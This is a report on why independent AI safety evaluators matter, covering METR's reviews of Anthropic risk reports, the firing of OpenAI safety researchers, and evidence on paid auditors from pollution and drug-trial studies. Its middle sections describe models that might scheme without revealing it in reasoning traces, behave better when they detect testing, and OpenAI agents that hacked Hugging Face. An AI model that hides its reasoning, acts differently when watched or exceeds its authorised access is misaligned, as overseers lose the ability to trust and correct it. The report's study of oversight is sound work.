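# Independence from frontier AI developers as a reason to found an outside safety organization

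## What does it mean for a safety organization to be independent of AI developers?

An independent AI safety organization studies or checks the dangers of advanced AI without belonging to a company that builds it. The companies behind the leading AI models test their own models and decide how much of the results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that the standard practice is for companies to "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The usefulness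 of such a pledge depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### Developers, their own safety teams, and the alternatives

A frontier developer, or developer for short, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is not a frontier developer under this definition, unless it significantly extends what the model can do.

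A developer's internal safety team consists of employees who test its models and work to make them safer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a typical process in which the team assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and then assesses the mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. The company repeats the testing and fixing until it decides whether to release the model, often with a report called a system card that summarizes the results. The team can see far more than any outsider, but it works for a company that wants to release its models, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

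Someone who wants to do safety work can join a safety team at a frontier developer, join an outside organization, or found a new one. An outside organization is a safety organization that no frontier developer owns or employs, whatever its legal form. Companies sometimes have an internal audit unit that is separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider such a unit independent enough to give credible assurance on its own.

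There are few outside organizations to join. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that a few dozen organizations worldwide work on evaluation. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Someone who joins an organization like METR inherits its rules, its reputation and its working relationships with developers. A founder can write new rules but has to earn developers' cooperation and the public's trust from scratch.

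### Five questions about independence

An outside organization can be independent of a developer in one respect but dependent on it in another. It therefore helps to consider separately who funds the organization, who employs its staff, who grants it access, who controls what it publishes, and who chooses what it studies.

Money is the most familiar of these. A developer can pay a fee, make a grant, or give something in kind, such as free use of its models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that evaluators should receive fair compensation. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to report a favourable finding, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on one.

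Researchers at an outside organization don't draw a salary from a developer, but they may have done so last year, still hold the company's shares, or hope to go back. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and requiring a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditor and developer, in either direction.

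Access means what an outsider may examine: the public product, unreleased models, internal data, documents or staff. It also includes reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, which developers often hide from outside users. Anybody can test the public product, but an outside organization normally needs the developer's permission to examine the rest. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the access it gets "ends up shaping the entire methodology". A law can grant access without the developer's permission. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, commented on draft European Union rules that would let the European Commission inspect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and would entitle it to every level of access that a developer gives its own employees.

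Editorial control is a developer's power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. Redaction is narrower and means removing specified confidential information from a report before publication. Some redaction is hard to avoid when a developer shares trade secrets or the details of a security weakness. But the boundary between redaction and editorial control depends on the contract, and a developer that may define "confidential" as it likes has, in effect, editorial control. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.

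The choice of what to study is the aspect of independence that gets the least attention. If a developer gives an evaluator a list of tests and asks it to confirm the results, the report may be accurate and still leave the worst risk unexamined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and criteria. Donors can also steer the agenda, so an organization with no ties to developers may still not choose its subjects freely.

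Suppose nine researchers start a nonprofit, which we can call Fernhill, to test whether AI models can break into corporate networks. Foundations cover all its costs. Nobody there works for a developer, although two people used to and one of them is thinking of returning. Fernhill wants to test a model before its release, which requires the developer's permission. The developer offers eight days with a version that refuses most hacking requests, and the contract requires Fernhill to get written consent before publishing anything about the model. Fernhill chooses its own tests, but the time limit and the refusals restrict which ones it can run.

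Fernhill is almost completely independent of the developer financially, but the developer has a veto over its access and publication. If the tests turn up something alarming, the developer can keep it from the public, however much of Fernhill's money comes from foundations. Fernhill could avoid the contract by testing only public products, but it would then learn about each model after release, when a warning is less useful. A reader who worries about suppressed results should prefer a security firm that charges the developer a fee but has a contractual right to publish whatever it finds, even though most people would call Fernhill more independent.

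### Kinds of outside organization

The same five questions apply to bodies that do quite different jobs.

- An evaluator measures what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well a developer controls it. METR and Apollo Research are evaluators, and so is SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.
- An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports whether they hold.
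- A standards body writes the rules that auditors and evaluators apply. In American financial auditing this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. For now there are voluntary standards such as AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted.
- A research nonprofit produces methods and findings for anybody to use, developers included. Redwood Research, which works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, is one.
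- A watchdog follows what developers do in public and presses them, or lawmakers, to do better. The Future of Life Institute does much of its work in this way, and needs no developer's permission for it.
- A commercial tester sells assessment as a service, often beside other lines of business. The consulting firm Accenture now does this for Anthropic.
- A state institute evaluates models for a government. Ten members, among them the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). A state institute does not live on developers' money, but it answers to politicians, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists.

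These categories overlap. METR evaluates models and reviews developers' arguments about risk, and according to METR's *Careers* page it has also contributed to AEF-1.

### Evaluating, auditing and embedding

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and measure its responses. They might find, for example, that it completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks under certain conditions. An audit may include evaluations, but it must also judge whether a claim is true or a standard is met. If a developer claims that its safeguards stop customers from using the model for hacking, an auditor would look for evidence in test logs, internal documents and interviews with staff, run more tests where that evidence was insufficient, and report whether the claim is supported. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a combination of verifying particular claims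 and evaluating against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

METR has had to insist on this difference. Its researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release and did similar work on Anthropic's Claude, and some people came to think of METR as the auditor of both. METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, writing that these were informal pilots or research collaborations and did not provide meaningful oversight. A nondisclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to report its findings outside the companies. No one had formally committed to considering the findings when deciding whether to deploy the models. METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers, then part of the Alignment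 Research Center, could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had the final deployed version, which was better at solving problems. As in Fernhill's case, the developers controlled both access and publication.

Later work came closer to auditing. In October 2025 METR published an external review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A risk report is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. According to the review, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose, where an auditor still relies heavily on what the company supplies.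 That classification deserves some caution, because three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and the paper also states that frontier AI auditing in its full sense does not yet exist. Still, the reviews can go against the developer. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined the part of a later Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

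An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with Accenture, in mid-September 2026. "Embedded" describes where people sit and what they can see, so embedded staff might carry out evaluations, an audit or both. Embedding settles only one of the five questions, access. NPR noted that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of its AI tools in companies.

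### Independence in fact and in appearance

An outsider cannot know whether that second relationship biases Accenture's evaluators. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, and they distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. TXCPA's *A Refresher on Auditor Independence* (2026), written for accountants in Texas, defines independence in fact as the auditor's "mental objectivity and impartiality when performing an engagement". Independence in appearance means avoiding situations in which a reasonable third party who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor's objectivity was impaired.

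American securities law requires auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its rules in 2000, it treated independence as a state of mind, but added a test of appearance because other people can judge a state of mind only from the outside. Under the rule, quoted in Zuckerman Law's *Violations of Auditor Independence Rules*, an accountant fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the accountant cannot judge impartially. The test of appearance therefore depends on facts that anybody can check, such as contracts, shareholdings and jobs, rather than on rumour or first impressions. The SEC staff statement *The Importance of High Quality Independent Audits and Effective Audit Committee Oversight* (2021) lists four warning signs: the auditor shares an interest with the client or has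 one that conflicts with the client's, audits its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or acts as the client's advocate. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer would have to be careful not to act as an employee while working beside them.

Independence in fact matters because a biased assessor gets things wrong. Even an honest researcher who likes the people at a company, or hopes to work there, may read an ambiguous result generously without noticing. Independence in appearance matters because a finding has to convince people who did not take part in the assessment. The SEC (2020) noted that investors derive less confidence from an auditor's report if they do not perceive the auditor as independent. For AI, apparent bias is a bigger problem when the finding is favourable. A warning that a model is dangerous is more believable from an evaluator with close ties to the developer,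 because it goes against the evaluator's interest. But if the same evaluator says the model is safe, a sceptic cannot tell whether the finding reflects sound judgment or friendship.

Independence from developers does not guarantee impartiality. An organization whose founders and donors already believe that AI is extremely dangerous has its own reasons to prefer an alarming result. The accounting rules would not cover this motive, since they concern the auditor's relation to its client, but a fair-minded reader should take it into account.

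AI evaluation also differs from accounting in how independence is enforced. The SEC can refuse to recognize an accountant as independent, and a public company needs an auditor who meets the SEC's standard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that only a legal mandate for outside evaluations would change the balance of power between evaluators and companies. NPR reported that no such mandate existed, and that the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators. Evaluators that adopt AEF-1 disclose their conflicts of interest, and each reader decides which ones are disqualifying.

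## What can an outside organization do that a developer's own safety team cannot?

A developer's internal safety team can see far more than an outsider, so the case for an outside organization has to rest on something other than knowledge. It rests on five claims: that people may believe an outsider where they would not believe the company, and that an outsider can say publicly that a company's safety argument fails, examine several companies, study things that no company wants studied, and continue its work when a company changes its policy.

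Some of these claims are much better supported than others. Most of the evidence comes from METR's dealings with Anthropic, which has let METR review four of its risk reports, in whole or in part, and publish the results.

### Saying that a company's argument fails

In the October 2025 review, which concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to keep signs of scheming out of its reasoning traces. This mattered because a model trained that way might keep scheming without writing it down. Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible training pressure on the traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

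Anthropic corrected this answer because an outsider asked for the details. An internal reviewer could have asked the same question, and Anthropic had internal reviewers. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a parallel review, and METR read a draft of it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR still objected that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without writing about them, and that it might recognize when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better then. But METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. It also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication.

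In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was again that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of whether the model behaves as intended. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers cannot have that evidence before a release, when a review would be most useful.

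This time METR published two reviews, one of Anthropic's original report of 11 February and one of the revised version of 3 March, and recommended the first to readers. If METR had published only the second, nobody outside would have known what Anthropic had originally argued.

METR's May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do a research team's job might speed up work on weapons or on still more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

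METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. Five employees nevertheless gave a less reassuring one. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of the review, METR said that Anthropic had miscounted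 this missing response as a negative one.

METR also found a gap in the logic, because a model that cannot fully automate AI research may still accelerate it enormously. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only decided what to investigate, progress could become much faster and much more dangerous.

All of these objections concerned Anthropic's evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

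Anthropic planned corrections in response. METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements, a word the risk report had left out. Because of these planned corrections, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from an updated version of its review, but it kept its complaints about the answer options and about acceleration short of full automation.

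A careful employee could have found every one of these faults. Anthropic also had an internal review of this report, which may have found some of them. METR's review is public, but Anthropic shared the internal one with METR in a nonpublic document.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its criticism, because the two had a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by mid-October 2026 Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and kept only a right to narrowly defined redactions.

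An outside organization can also dispute a developer's claim without inside access. Anthropic had suggested that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as many hours. Redwood could publish this without anyone's permission, but it had to guess what Anthropic meant.

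### Being believed

If Anthropic announces that AI has doubled the speed of its research, some readers may take this as a warning, but others may see an advertisement, especially if the company is about to go public. Anthropic was planning to go public in November 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is funded by donations and has nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price.

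METR published its own answer to the question on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

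The central measurement is based on a single score that Anthropic calculates from its models' results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The score is Anthropic's version of an index created by the research institute Epoch AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the score had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

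The number is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. METR's other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

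METR guessed that AI had caused most of this acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought something other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR had good reason not to take this at face value. In its May 2026 survey, people typically reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but reported an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work (METR 2026). METR had doubts about these lower numbers too.

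METR staff disagreed somewhat about the estimate, according to NDTV. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) had considered the same question. He calculated from Anthropic's figures on code that AI coding tools more than doubled a researcher's output, but said others at METR disagreed.

Anthropic had already published its own estimates. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

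These numbers and METR's 1.9 do not all measure the same thing. In August Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared recent growth in benchmark scores with earlier growth, whatever the cause. The September figure is a lower bound, and thezvi calls it only a "speedup", which could refer to either comparison.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that by roughly 1.7. AI's true multiplier would be somewhat higher, since researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. Given how uncertain all of these numbers are, METR's assessment is compatible with both of Anthropic's statements.

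The August risk report suggests that METR added something even though Anthropic had already said much the same thing, because METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it would have left readers less concerned than Anthropic's own analysts were.

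The same gap matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for how much AI can accelerate research before the company must treat the risk differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment that thezvi quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

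Readers can check very little of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

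Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks".

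I think most people would find that argument reasonable. But commercial caution and concern for safety are both reasons to remove the same passages, so an outsider cannot tell which one explains a particular case.

The remaining evidence allows other interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's published chart and found that the points also fitted quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had seen far more than the chart, but dprkay could not use that evidence. METR also reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. People who trust METR therefore learned that a well-informed outsider with no financial stake thinks the pace has doubled, but others learned rather little.

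### Employees who talk to outsiders

Outside organizations are needed partly because internal researchers can't tell the public everything they know. Still, over a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. In September, Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, which quotes the post.

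OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang along with Korbak. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had also been the technical contact for an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives their accounts. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

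Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for safety work. It told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared, a research leader wrote that the company does not fire employees for raising concerns. The leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

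*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the allegation concerned information shared with an outside safety organization. The public evidence does not settle who is right, and both sides could be telling the truth, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. OpenAI both writes the rules on what its employees may share and decides whether someone has broken them. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, one of them from a team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI.

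METR's researchers also have to keep developers' secrets, but a developer cannot fire them. At worst, it can end their access and perhaps sue. However, the three former employees warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on their colleagues. If they are right, outside evaluators will suffer too, because they depend on employees who are willing to answer questions.

### What insiders do better

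Independent outsiders can still be wrong. thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's staff had been describing much larger effects for months. They may have exaggerated, but eleven weeks of access brought METR closer to their view. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

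Developers also publish findings that they could have kept to themselves or presented more flatteringly. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code as before, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that AI is far less capable at real research work than benchmarks suggest, a conclusion that reflects poorly on both companies' products. But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. Naam could use little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released anything as detailed.

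METR saw Anthropic's evidence by invitation. The two had started the process earlier in the year because they expected progress to keep accelerating. CNA reports that experts worry about the independence of evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer with something to hide could have declined to take part. The November assessment is therefore good evidence of what an outsider can learn when a company cooperates, but very little evidence of what it could learn without that cooperation.

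### Looking across companies

A developer's safety team can test a competitor's public products, but the competitor will not normally show it unreleased models or internal data. An outside organization can ask several companies for both. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess companies one by one and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Its Frontier Risk Report followed in May 2026.

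Comparing developers can change how a finding looks. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Progress can evidently speed up for reasons other than AI helping researchers, and someone who looked at only one company might mistake one cause for the other.

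An Anthropic employee could also have done Epoch's analysis, since it relies on public data. An outsider's distinctive advantage is that it can compare private evidence from different companies, but confidentiality makes this difficult. During the 2025 review, METR needed permission even to talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had found in testing an early version of Opus 4.

### Unwelcome subjects and changes of policy

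An outside organization can study questions that no company wants studied. METR, for example, ran randomized trials to test whether AI tools make programmers faster. A company that sells such tools has little reason to fund a trial that might find they don't help. The experience was also one reason METR distrusted Anthropic's employee survey. METR's work at Anthropic is not an example of studying an unwanted question, because Anthropic wanted that question studied.

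METR was free to choose this subject but still found it hard to study. In February 2026 it announced that its latest data were only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown (METR, 2026). More and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believed had further skewed who volunteered.

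The remaining claim is that outside organizations last longer than a company's promises. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had abandoned the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4, although the original promise had also covered early-warning tests. The company's main list of policy changes did not explicitly mention the commitment's removal, but a document linked from the same page discussed it.

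An outsider can keep measuring the company against its old policy, while an internal safety team has to work under the new one, whatever its members think of it. But the outsider doesn't have to be a safety organization, because the work only requires keeping the old documents and reading the new ones. Obsolete, a news publication, found the discrepancy without any special access.

A company can more easily stop work that depends on access it grants. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, though OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. METR could still test public models after such a break, as it did for a study published on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.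 Tests of public models would have missed part of what METR found at Anthropic, where the newest models in the assessment were unreleased.

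## Do inspectors report differently when the inspected company pays them?

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and part of its credibility depends on people thinking that payment influences what inspectors report. The good evidence on whether it does comes mostly from pollution control, medicine and finance, where outsiders have checked companies' claims for much longer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

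Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories that could pollute heavily. The factory picks a certified audit firm and pays it. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

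Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. For a random half of them, they made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
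- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

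The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of those factories, which showed how inaccurate the usual reports were.

For dust and other particles in the air, auditors under the old system reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit. They put 73% of factories just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same factories, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

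The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

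Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings count for less. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

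The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether auditors report more honestly just because someone other than the factory pays them. Auditors under the new system were no longer paid by the factory, but they also earned nearly twice as much, knew that someone might check their work, and later earned more for being accurate. The sample was too small to test each change on a separate group of factories.

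Duflo and colleagues also doubt that every change would work on its own. If a central pool paid the fee but factories still chose their auditors, they could keep choosing lenient ones. Auditors might have taken higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody had checked their work.

The evidence on the separate effects is limited, and none of it comes from randomization. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Tentative evidence also suggests that after engineers had recently checked one of an auditor's factories, the auditor reported more accurately at factories under the old system, where the factory still picked and paid it. If that result holds up, checks can make inspectors more honest even when the inspected company pays them.

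### Company-funded drug trials

Sponsors of drug trials aren't chosen at random, so the medical evidence is weaker in this respect, but there is far more of it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the first result as moderate-quality evidence and the second as low-quality. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

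Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomized patients or kept track of them. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checklists for bias do not detect whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable.

A company can get a favourable result in many ways without inventing data. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) relays the reviewers' list of them, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and "spins" the conclusions. Suppose a company compares its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one. It can randomize and blind the trial perfectly, report every number correctly, and still mislead doctors about which drug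 is better.

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes how Merck used most of the available design choices to improve results across its published trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. These choices included the comparison drug, the dose, the type of patient and the length of the trial. Companies can also leave unfavorable trials unpublished. Among antidepressant trials that companies submitted to regulators, the positive ones were much more likely to appear in journals, which made the drugs look more effective than they were. Sismondo also describes outright misconduct, but a bias of this size can arise without it.

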